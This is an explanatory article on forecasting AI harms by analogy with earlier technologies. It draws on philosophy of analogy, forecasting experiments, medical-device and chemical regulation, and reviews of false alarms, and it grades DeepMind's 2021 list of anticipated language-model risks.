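# Predicting AI harms by analogy with earlier technologies

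## How a harm is inferred from an earlier technology

Prediction by analogy means inferring what a new thing will do from what a similar, better-known thing has done. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it heavily because older technologies have a record to study, while many of the harms they expect from AI have not happened yet. Researchers and campaigners have warned that chatbots will absorb people's time as social media feeds do, that AI tools will help criminals as earlier hacking tools did, and that advanced AI could bring a catastrophe like the one people feared from nuclear weapons. Enough time has passed to check some of these warnings.

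In *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (2024), Andrews discusses analogy alongside two other methods, studying how people will fit a new device into their everyday habits and modelling how a whole economy or ecosystem will respond to it. He describes analogy as a mental shortcut. It needs little data, so people use it early, when little data exists.

The source technology is the earlier one, whose history serves as evidence. The target technology is the newer one, here an AI system. A projected harm is one that someone expects from the target because the source caused it, or because people thought it did. It is unobserved if nobody has documented it in the target when the projection is made.

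### The parts of the inference

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the basic form of the argument. The source S resembles the target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, which is the harm when the argument is a warning. Therefore T also has Q, or something like it.

This form of argument does not guarantee its conclusion. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S shape, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets circle the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose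 that they were inhabited. His argument has the same form as Schaumann's, but nobody has found inhabitants on those planets.

Counting similarities does not help much either. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

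Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, offered a clearer way to lay out such arguments in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. Her simplest case, as Bartha explains in *Analogy in the natural sciences* (2015), is someone wondering whether there are humans on the moon. Hesse lists the features of Earth in one column and those of the moon beside them. Both are spherical, which belongs to the positive analogy, the known similarities. Earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none, which belongs to the negative analogy, the known differences. Earth has humans, but the person doesn't know whether the moon does. That entry belongs to the neutral analogy, the features of the source (here, Earth) that may or may not carry over, which is where an unobserved harm always starts out.

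The table's rows show similarities and differences between the two domains, and each column shows connections within a single domain. These connections are usually causal, such as humans' need for air. Hesse required a good analogical argument to have some observable similarity across the rows, a causal connection in the source column, and no essential feature of the source that the target is known to lack. The argument that there are people on the moon fails the third condition because the moon is known to lack air.

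Bartha thinks Hesse's conditions are broadly right but too strict, because an analogy can succeed without a known causal link. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he correctly predicted that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal, only a strong correlation.

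The psychologist Dedre Gentner asked which features people carry over when they understand an analogy. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, separated attributes, which describe one object, from relations, which connect two or more. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else, whether or not both are cylinders. When two things share attributes and little else, Gentner called the match "mere appearance", with very limited power to explain.

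Some relations also matter more than others. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets, because mass is part of a connected system with force, distance and orbit. They drop the fact that the sun is hotter, which is outside that system. Gentner called this preference for connected systems the systematicity principle. The most familiar link between facts is cause, as when a puncture in a full vessel causes water to flow out. When someone judges a projected harm, a causal chain that both technologies share therefore deserves more weight than a similarity in appearance.

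However, Gentner's rule concerns only structure, and she treated the truth of the resulting inference as a separate matter. Structure can mislead, as an analogy between Antarctic lakes and Mars shows. Microbes live in the frozen lakes, which might suggest life on Mars. The lakes match the frozen Mars of today more closely than they match the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, so under the rule, the analogy supports life on Mars now more strongly than life then. But cold makes life less likely, so the extra similarity weakens the conclusion.

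Bartha's own account starts with the source column. There must first be a clear connection, within the source, between the features that the two domains share and the feature to be projected. He calls this the prior association. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, turns this into a procedure:

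1. List the critical factors, meaning the features of the source that play an essential part in producing the outcome.
2. Find the corresponding features in the target.
3. Check that at least one of them is known to be present there.
4. Check that none of them is known to be absent.

In predicting a harm by analogy, the most important factor is the shared cause, which is the property that produced the harm in the earlier technology and is also present in AI. A disanalogy is a difference between the two technologies that affects whether AI would cause the same harm. Other differences can be ignored, however striking they are.

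An argument that passes shows only that the projected feature is a serious possibility worth investigating. Bartha doesn't assign it a probability, and he accepts that good analogical arguments sometimes have false conclusions. Another philosopher, John Norton, doubts that any general scheme can sort good analogies from bad and thinks each one depends on facts specific to its subject. Bartha agrees that no universal rule exists but still finds a checklist useful. For AI, the disagreement makes little practical difference, because the checklist can't be filled in without those specific facts.

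### A worked example: chatbots and recommender systems

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described 21 risks of language models in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). Language models are AI systems trained to predict text, and current chatbots run on them. The survey marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". Under one anticipated risk, that chatbots might exploit users' trust, it added a comparison with recommender systems, software that chooses what each user sees next, usually by predicting what the user will click or watch.

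An earlier study had found that online video recommenders "induce excessive use behaviour", and a review had linked recommenders to polarisation and reduced well-being. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that "if similar patterns were to emerge" with conversational agents, users might feel that their time had not been well spent, and their well-being might fall.

Set out in Hesse's manner, the comparison looks like this.

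| Feature | Recommender systems (source) | Conversational agents in 2021 (target) | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output comes from a statistical prediction | Yes | Yes, if built on a language model | Positive |
| Users may follow its suggestions | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Developers optimise it for metrics such as engagement | Yes, on many platforms | Not in language modelling itself; possible in a finished product | Negative for the bare model, neutral for products |
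| A user's question starts each exchange | Often not | Usually | Negative |
| Excessive use and lower well-being | Reported | Unknown | Neutral: this is the projected harm |

The top two rows give the inference very little support, because plenty of software, including weather apps, makes predictions and suggestions without taking up much of people's time. The inference needs a cause, and Weidinger and colleagues identified a possible one when they wrote that the comparison holds "especially where" an agent's output is optimised for the metrics that recommenders commonly use. With recommenders, the causal story is roughly that a company measures how long people watch or how often they click, then trains its system to raise that number. The system learns to serve whatever keeps people there, and some of them stay longer than is good for them.

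The bare language models of 2021 lacked that cause. Elsewhere in the same report, Weidinger and colleagues state that the formal objective of language modelling is to represent accurately the language of the training text, and training on that objective alone does not reward a model for keeping users longer. The inference therefore fails Bartha's last check if it is about those models, because the critical factor was known to be missing, but it passes if it is about products that companies might later build on them. Nothing known in 2021 prevented a developer from adding further training aimed at ratings, return visits or time spent. The forecast therefore relied on an unstated premise about what companies would choose to do, and no fact about recommender systems could show whether that premise was true.

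Recommenders and language models had other known differences. A feed can supply the next item unasked, while the report's examples assume that a person types a prompt and the model answers. A language model also writes its own material instead of picking from what already exists, as a recommender does. Most chatbots and voice assistants in use at the time did not run on language models, so there was hardly any experience with ones that did.

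Chatbots also differ from video sites in a way that could make excessive use more likely, because people tell a conversational partner things they would not tell a video site. Weidinger and colleagues noted that developers could use such disclosures to create addictive applications. They also cited research in which people gave more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. Excessive use could therefore arise through trust and disclosure even if nobody optimised for engagement. In 2021, it was unclear whether it would arise in either way.

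### Analogies that predict and analogies that persuade

Many comparisons between AI and other things are not forecasts. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 of them, including AI as a brain, an alien, a slave, a stochastic parrot, a judge, a pollutant, the new electricity and a counterpart to nuclear weapons. Maas describes five ways these comparisons affect policy: they influence what inventors build, which effects scholars study, which issues reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame those issues, and how legislators and courts respond.

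The clearest contrast with prediction is in court, where analogies are used to decide how existing law applies to a technology. When artists sued the makers of AI image generators for copyright infringement, they called the models "sophisticated collage tools" that hold compressed copies of their work. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement. Each comparison would put the models under a different part of copyright law.

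A metaphor can also persuade people without giving them any new information. Maas describes a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order responses. Those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures, though a smaller majority of them still favoured law and order.

Maas holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is reasonable when a comparison is used to choose a law or frame a debate, but a predictive analogy can be wrong, because the predicted harm may not occur. People often use one comparison for both purposes. "AI is like nuclear weapons" may be an argument for an international inspectorate, a forecast of catastrophe, or both. Only the forecast can be checked against events, and only if it specifies a harm that might not occur.

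### Grading what happened

In Hesse's terms, checking a prediction means moving an entry out of the neutral analogy and into the positive or the negative. The answer can differ from one target to the next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which succeeded with hydrogen and failed for atoms with more than one electron. A harm carried over from an older technology may likewise appear in one kind of AI product and be missing from another, and simple hits and misses would hide a good deal. Five grades allow for more of what can happen:

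- Occurred as projected: the harm appeared, at about the expected scale, through the shared cause.
- Occurred by another route: the harm appeared, but something other than the shared cause produced it.
- Occurred on a smaller scale: the harm is documented, but it is rarer or milder than the projection implied.
- Not seen: the target has been in wide use, people have looked for the harm, and they have not found it.
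- Cannot yet be judged: the conditions for the harm have not arisen, or the evidence is too thin or too divided.

The second grade matters because people choose remedies based on what they think causes a harm. Suppose chatbot users did spend unhealthy amounts of time with their chatbots, but because the software seemed human and not because anyone had trained it on engagement. A warning based on recommender systems would have been right about the harm, but a ban on engagement metrics would have done little to stop it. Where older tools already allow the same harm, its scale should be judged by marginal risk, which is the harm that the new technology adds.

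Three problems make the grades hard to assign. One is the self-defeating forecast, a warning that looks false afterwards because it led people to prevent the harm it predicted. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives discrimination by algorithms as an example in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. He writes that anyone who had read the research on biased machine learning might reasonably have feared more damage than has so far occurred. Researchers showed early on that carelessly deployed models would have predictable biases, proposed ways to reduce them, and argued against using systems that could not be fixed. Lazar credits that work with limiting the harm, so the lower damage does not show that the fears were overblown.

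He may well be right, but the claim is difficult to test because nobody can observe what would have happened if those researchers had kept quiet. Harm would also have been low if the danger had always been modest. If every failed warning could be excused this way, no warning could ever count as wrong. A fair compromise is to ask for evidence that a company changed or withdrew a product, or that a regulator adopted a rule, in response to the warning and before the harm would have been expected.

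The claim about the earlier technology can also be wrong. Lazar recalls early predictions that the internet and its recommendation algorithms would trap people in "filter bubbles", where they meet only views like their own, and says that things turned out to be much more complicated. He is blunter about the fear that microtargeted advertising would turn people into puppets, citing research that found modest effects, if any. Weidinger and colleagues reported findings that some recommenders push users towards more extreme views, and cited counterexamples in the same footnote. If the earlier technology never caused the harm, Bartha's prior association is missing, and a forecast that AI will cause it can be right only by luck. If the harm then doesn't appear in AI, its absence is not evidence about whether harms carry over from one technology to another.

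The remaining problem is hindsight. With 55 analogies in circulation, anyone who already knows how things turned out can find a precedent that makes the outcome seem predictable. This is easier because people tend to recall cases that look similar on the surface. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment in which people had to argue a case by drawing on popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the case resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying situation matched. Gentner also reports that people produce many more analogies when asked to persuade than when given a memory task. The precedents people cite in arguments about AI are therefore likely to be vivid and convenient, whether or not they share a cause with the case at hand.

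The best protection against choosing an analogy in hindsight is a dated text that names the source of its analogy and the projected harm before anyone knows the result. Franklin did this with lightning, ending his list of its similarities to electricity with "Let the experiment be made." Such texts are uncommon, and Lazar remarks that it is hard to find a futurist who holds himself accountable for his past predictions. Weidinger and colleagues finished their report in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT brought language models to a mass public, so they did not choose their comparison to fit the outcome, though it may have had other faults.

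## How accurate prediction by analogy has been where it was scored

Few researchers have measured how often forecasts made by analogy come true. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) searched academic databases for such evidence, appealed to two professional mailing lists with more than 800 members in total, and contacted leading researchers. They found one relevant study, in which psychologists asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take them. Most were too optimistic, but those who had first thought about similar past tasks were less so, and were twice as likely to finish before their own estimate.

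Green and Armstrong suspected that people stop at the first analogy that supports what they already believe. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on only one comparison, with the British port of Milford Haven. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

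A more thorough search for similar cases can change a forecast a great deal. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a small team designing a school curriculum, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague to think of similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The curriculum project ended up taking eight years.

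### An experiment with eight disguised conflicts

Green and Armstrong turned this kind of search into a procedure with five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes if there is one.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without worrying yet about how close they are.
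4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, scores each analogy from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes.
5. The administrator uses a fixed rule to turn these answers into a forecast.

In the experiment, the official forecast was the outcome of whichever analogy the expert had scored as most similar. Green and Armstrong used this rule, rather than letting the experts choose the forecast, because they assumed that experts have useful information but are bad at combining it.

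They tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile bid for a telephone company, and a confrontation between two countries over a new dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and discarded eight sets of answers from experts who still recognised the conflict. The experts chose among three to six possible outcomes for each conflict, so random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. The percentages below are averages across the conflicts.

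| Basis of the forecast | Correct | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28% | – |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% | 97 |
| Experts with one analogy | 38% | 53 |
| Experts with two or more analogies | 56% | 44 |
| Experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Forecasts made with structured analogies were more accurate than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided experts were right 73% of the time and those using structured analogies 57%. The accuracy of structured analogies also varied widely between conflicts. It was 92% for the dam but 8% for the telephone company.

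Experts who thought of one analogy picked the right outcome 38% of the time, only slightly more often than the 34% for experts who were asked for analogies and could not think of any. Having several analogies helped much more, but accuracy fell to 39% or 40% when Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all 210 analogies. It worked better to think of several analogies and then use the closest one.

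Experts also made their own predictions after listing their analogies. In 22 cases their prediction differed from the outcome their analogies implied, and only 25% of those predictions were right. The mechanical rule, applied to the same experts' analogies, was right 45% of the time. Neither long experience of managing conflicts nor discussion with colleagues improved the forecasts. Knowing the earlier case at first hand, or through someone close, seemed to help. Those forecasts were 49% accurate, compared with 37% for forecasts that relied on other people's accounts.

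These results are encouraging, but they come from only eight conflicts, and the 60% figure is based on about three forecasts per conflict. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to methods at random. Experts who could not think of an analogy were counted as unaided, so everyone in the analogy group had at least one in mind. People who can recall several similar cases may simply know more about the subject, and that knowledge, rather than the analogies, could explain part of their accuracy.

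A bigger difficulty in applying the results to technology is that the experts were predicting what people would decide in a familiar kind of dispute, and they had a short list of outcomes that included the right one. Nobody has such a list for the harms of a new AI system. The experiment supports looking for several well-understood precedents, but it doesn't show how often warnings about AI are right.

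A later test was closer to technology policy and gave a weaker result. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues asked 55 experts about two government schemes in a European Union country, one that subsidised laptops for students and one that taught parents about internet safety. The experts predicted five figures, such as the share of eligible students who would buy a laptop and the number of weeks before half of them had joined the scheme.

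Twenty experts used their unaided judgement, and another twenty used a simplified version of structured analogies in which they made the final forecast themselves. On average, the analogy group's percentage errors were 8.4% smaller, but the group did worse on two of the five questions, and its whole advantage came from the question about weeks. Without that question, its average error would have been about 72% of the true figure, compared with 65% for the unaided group.

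Five experts who met in a restaurant did far better. They compared analogies and agreed on joint forecasts, with errors 54.4% smaller than those of the unaided group. Individuals in the analogy group had each recalled about one analogy per scheme, or fewer, while the restaurant group pooled three or four. That fits Green and Armstrong's finding that several analogies are better than one, but conflicts with their finding that collaboration did not help. There was only one such group, and all five members ranked as highly expert, so the meeting may not be the reason their errors were smaller.

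### Chemicals and hip implants judged by their relatives

Some regulators cannot wait for a harm to appear, so they use analogy as a formal part of their work. Companies make far more chemicals than anyone has fully tested. In a method called read-across, a toxicologist may judge an untested chemical by the test results for chemicals with a similar structure.

Chemicals with similar structures can have different effects, because a chemical's effects often depend on what the body turns it into. The solvent hexane can damage the nerves of the hands and feet because the body converts it into a compound that attacks nerve fibres. Heptane has just one more carbon atom in its chain, but the body makes very little of any such compound from it. Anyone who judged by structure alone would wrongly expect heptane to cause the same nerve damage.

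US regulation of medical devices uses analogy to infer safety instead of harm. Through its 510(k) route, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear many new devices without new clinical trials if the manufacturer shows that each is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called the predicate.

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one of these comparisons back through earlier devices. The implant was the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. Its predicates, the earlier devices it was compared to, had predicates of their own, going back to devices that were on the market before Congress gave the FDA its powers over them in 1976. In total, the comparisons involved 95 different devices.

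A finding of substantial equivalence was weak evidence that a device was safe. As Ardaugh and colleagues explain, it means only that the FDA considers the new device no less safe and effective than its predicate. Many predicates had never been assessed for safety. A manufacturer could even cite a device that its maker had voluntarily recalled, as long as the FDA had not formally removed it from the market and no court had found it adulterated or misbranded.

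Some comparisons involved no new testing. In the FDA's 2004 file on another metal hip system, made by Biomet, the manufacturer's summary has "None provided" under both clinical and non-clinical testing. This shows how heavily a review could rely on resemblance to an earlier device, though it does not show that Biomet's implant was faulty.

DePuy Orthopaedics (2008) listed its ASR XL hip implant as class III, the FDA's highest-risk category, in the summary it submitted to the agency. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008. DePuy began recalling it in August 2010, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR XL Acetabular Cup System* (2011). Registries around the world have since shown that patients with metal-on-metal hips need repeat surgery much more often than doctors had expected, according to Medtech Insight's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips*.

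Bartha's first requirement, a clear connection within the source, was missing. The earlier hips could be good evidence that the new one was safe only if someone had shown that they were safe. Small differences also add up along the chain, so the last device may have little in common with the first even if each closely resembles the one before it. Manufacturers could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, and two parts that work well separately may not work well together. An AI company that judged each new model safe because it resembled the previous one would run the same risk.

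### False alarms and recurring panics

Past warnings about technology can also be scored, because scientists have had decades to investigate some of them. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review by Hansen and Tickner that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, examined 88 warnings that critics had dismissed as overreactions and found that only four were clear false alarms.

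Hansen and Tickner searched for cases that other writers had called false alarms, and most came from a few books and articles criticising health scares and regulation. They counted a case as false only if a regulator had acted on the warning and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger was not real. Because they did not start with a list of all warnings and check how many came true, 4 out of 88 is not an error rate for the people who raise alarms.

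The 88 cases divide as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Nobody regulated in response to the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The rule about regulation excludes a case that most people would call a false alarm, the scare over autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Hansen and Tickner put it among the 11 unregulated alarms, because health agencies never restricted the vaccine and went on recommending it. Large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism, and most of the scientists behind the original paper withdrew their support for it. Meanwhile, frightened parents in Britain had kept their children from being vaccinated.

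The review is more convincing as a warning about critics. The danger was real in 28 of the cases that critics had called overreactions, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, and 32 cases were still open when the review appeared. Critics were sometimes too quick to treat a lack of proof as proof of safety. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but a sample chosen in this way cannot establish that.

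One of the trade-off cases comes close to a documented self-defeating forecast. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve cured meat, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the harmful compounds. Critics later called the warning one of the great unfounded health scares, but people had acted on it and reduced the exposure. Nobody can say how many cancers this prevented, if any.

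The four false alarms concerned swine flu, saccharin, the maize disease southern corn leaf blight, and irradiated food. Hansen and Tickner see few parallels among them. Yet in three of the four, officials relied on a precedent that resembled the new case but differed in an important way.

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with swine flu and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Scientists also believed that new flu strains always led to major epidemics and that dangerous ones came back every sixty or seventy years. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country.

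Some evidence already suggested that the new virus was less dangerous than the 1918 one. British researchers had given it to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also suggested a mild disease. These results were direct evidence of how dangerous the new virus was, unlike its similarity to the 1918 virus. The pandemic never came, and officials suspended the vaccination programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disorder after about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine. By mid-December, 107 cases of the disorder and six deaths had been reported.

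Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and on that precedent the US government required a warning label in 1977. Most scientists now think the mechanism that caused the cancer is specific to rats. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case the blight that had destroyed crops in 1970 did so again. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

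Officials could not have known all this at the time, and Hansen and Tickner defend most of the decisions as reasonable. With flu in particular, failing to act on a real threat could have done enormous harm. An analogy may justify a precaution even when the predicted harm is unlikely.

A smaller collection of cases gives a better idea of how often alarms are right. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University re-examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had listed in a 1977 book. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to a review in the magazine Resources, *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Lawless made his list before many of the answers were known, so he could not have picked the cases to fit today's verdicts. But they were the most prominent controversies of their time, and all concerned health.

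Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was valid. Warnings were more often valid when they began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a campaign group. The amount of media attention a warning received was unrelated to whether it was valid.

Warnings about entertainment and communications technology seem to have been much less accurate. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films, and compared them to alcoholics. Today many parents would prefer their children to listen to radio plays instead of looking at their phones.

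Similar fears later arose about comics, television, video games and social media. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comics contributed to children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring about laws restricting them. Youth aggression continued, and people later blamed it on video games and music lyrics.

Orben, a psychologist, divides the cycle into four stages. A new technology becomes popular and people start to worry about it, especially for children. Politicians take up the cause, which makes them look protective, but leave the search for answers to scientists. The scientists have little theory from earlier technologies to build on, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether the technology harms all children. By the time they reach better questions, such as which children it harms and which content is harmful, a newer technology has arrived and public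 attention has moved on.

In *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler examine how personal experience may shape people's ideas about which technologies corrupt the young, but they make no claim about whether any of those technologies is harmful. Orben explains why such worries keep coming back but does not count how many were right.

Hansen and Tickner seem to say that false alarms are rare, and Orben that they happen every decade or two, mainly because they count different things. If no regulator acted on the fear of radio addiction, Hansen and Tickner's rules would exclude it from the false alarms, as they exclude the vaccine scare. Comics did lead to new laws, but they would count as a false alarm only if strong evidence showed that they were harmless. Orben describes a field that rarely produces such evidence before interest fades.

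Hansen and Tickner's cases also differ from Orben's in subject. Most involve chemicals, drugs, food or disease, where researchers can often measure a dose and test a biological mechanism. Orben's involve media such as television and social media, whose effects depend much more on who is watching and what they watch. Warnings about chatbots and children's wellbeing are more like Orben's cases, so a clear answer may well take a long time.

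Repeated panics over new technologies show that public alarm is weak evidence of danger by itself, because it appears whether or not a technology is dangerous. But the radio panic does not prove that fears about chatbots are unfounded. That conclusion is also an argument by analogy, and it needs a shared cause. People worried about radio partly because it was new and popular with children, which is also true of chatbots. But a radio play cannot answer a lonely child or remember what the child said yesterday. If a harm comes from those abilities, the history of radio is little help in predicting it.

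### Software that looks for precedents

By 2026, the record of AI failures was large enough to search for precedents by computer. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that ranks past incidents by how relevant they are to a new AI product's risks. The system uses 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public record of AI failures and controversies, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products.

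RiskLens is an automated version of the comparison table in Hesse's work. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, describes each product and incident under eight headings, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The ranking program checks which headings match and gives each match a weight. It adds a score for how similar the written descriptions of the product and incident are, then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The user sees the top five incidents, together with scenarios and suggested precautions that a language model has written for the product.

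Tang and colleagues set the weights by having GPT-4o rate 50,000 pairs of products and incidents for relevance, then training the program to reproduce those ratings. The type of technology received the largest weight, followed by the field of use.

GPT-4o compared the incidents RiskLens found with those found by a simpler program that looks only at the similarity of the descriptions. Without being told which program had found which incident, it judged RiskLens's more relevant in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For a digital wallet that stores receipts, for example, RiskLens found a privacy breach in which users of the chatbot service Character.AI could see other people's private conversations, while the simpler program found a dispute over the images used to train Adobe's image generator. The privacy breach was the more useful warning, even though it came from a very different kind of product.

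The advantage also held for newer products. Tang and colleagues trained RiskLens on material up to October 2024 and tested it on 150 products from the following twenty months, when AI agents had become much more common. GPT-4o chose RiskLens 85.3% of the time.

In a separate study, 21 people with experience of AI used the system to assess a product. They rated their plans for assessing its risks more highly afterwards, but the study had no comparison group, so they might have improved their plans just by spending more time on them. The participants pointed out things that the eight headings missed, including existing safeguards, local law and how a failure had happened. Tang and colleagues added 13 headings, and the preference for RiskLens rose to 91.4%. But they had also changed the judging criteria to reflect the participants' suggestions, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

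In the expanded system, the mechanism behind a failure ranked only tenth of the 21 headings by weight, although it is the heading closest to a shared cause. Where a product runs, its field of use and its type of technology all had more weight. The program learned the weights from GPT-4o's assessments of relevance, so they are not evidence about what makes harms recur. The ranking is still worrying, because a system trained this way may place incidents that look similar above incidents that happened for the same reason. Gentner found the same tendency in people.

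The reported percentages do not measure forecasting accuracy either. GPT-4o supplied both the training ratings and the verdicts, so the program may have learned to produce output that GPT-4o rates highly. Tang and colleagues compared 50 of the verdicts with a human rater's and found 86% agreement, but the rater was one of the researchers. The rater was also judging relevance, as GPT-4o was, and an incident can seem highly relevant to a product that never causes such harm.

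Other tools aim only to help designers think of possible harms, and a designer can benefit from considering a danger that never materialises. Tang and colleagues describe Farsight, which finds incident reports similar to the instructions a developer is writing for an AI application. BLIP collects accounts of unwanted consequences from online articles, and AHA! uses language models to generate descriptions of how a system might harm different groups of people.

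A real test of forecasting would take the incidents that RiskLens recommended for products launched in late 2024, list the harms they implied, and check which of those harms the products had caused two years later. It would also have to count the harms RiskLens missed and compare the results with forecasts by people who had seen no precedents.

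## Ten harms anticipated for language models in 2021

A test of that kind requires a dated list of harms drawn up before anyone knew the outcome, such as the one in DeepMind's report of December 2021. Weidinger and colleagues labelled 11 of their 21 risks "observed", meaning that researchers had already documented them. These included toxic language, false medical advice and the leaking of personal data from training text. They labelled the other ten, which are the projections to check, "anticipated", meaning that establishing how likely they were would take further analysis.

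Six months later, the team published a shorter version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022). They explained that they had anticipated these risks from assessments of other language technologies, which makes them predictions by analogy. They expected to observe more of the anticipated risks over time. Two labels had already changed. Unequal access to the benefits of language models moved from "observed" to "anticipated", and disinformation moved from "anticipated" to "observed". Both versions cite much the same evidence for disinformation, including a student who used the language model GPT-3 to write convincing fake news, so the choice of label was partly a matter of judgement.

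| Anticipated harm | Main precedent cited in 2021 | Grade in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring private traits | Predictions about people from their social media posts | Cannot yet be judged |
| Revealing sensitive information | No clear earlier technology; software flaws discussed in a model's training text | Cannot yet be judged |
| Disinformation | Bots that flooded a public consultation and election debates | Occurred by another route |
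| Fraud | Mass email scams | Occurred by another route |
| Malicious code | An early AI coding assistant | Occurred as projected |
| Surveillance and censorship | Automated filtering of text | Cannot yet be judged |
| Over-trust in human-like systems | Earlier chatbots and robots | Occurred as projected |
| Exploiting users' trust | Chatbots that drew out private details; recommender systems | Cannot yet be judged |
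| Job quality and inequality | Industrial robots | Cannot yet be judged |
| Creative work | Medicines that imitate patented ones | Occurred on a smaller scale |

The grades for sensitive information, disinformation, malicious code, over-trust and the exploitation of trust are provisional, because they rest mainly on reported incidents. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 such incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. Political manipulation was the second most common harm, but the cases mostly involved deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) rather than the mass-produced text that the DeepMind team had in mind. People had trusted chatbots enough to present the chatbots' fabrications in court. The 2021 projection about code was only that coding assistants might help people write malware, and attackers now use AI in this way. Leaks of confidential information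 and manipulation by chatbots appeared too rarely to support a conclusion.

### Private traits

Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to guess people's gender, religion, income or sexual orientation from what they typed, even if the training text contained nothing about those people. Researchers had already used tweets to predict users' ages, political leanings and relapses into addiction. A question typed to a chatbot can reveal as much as a tweet. An employer or government agency could use such guesses to discriminate, and wrong guesses would also do harm if people believed them.

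AI systems can now often identify anonymous writers. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right.

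The agent used the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, but it took minutes to do work that could take a person hours, and cost $1 to $4 per profile. The marginal risk therefore comes mostly from the low price, which makes it practical to search for people who would never have been worth an investigator's time. However, these users had not tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

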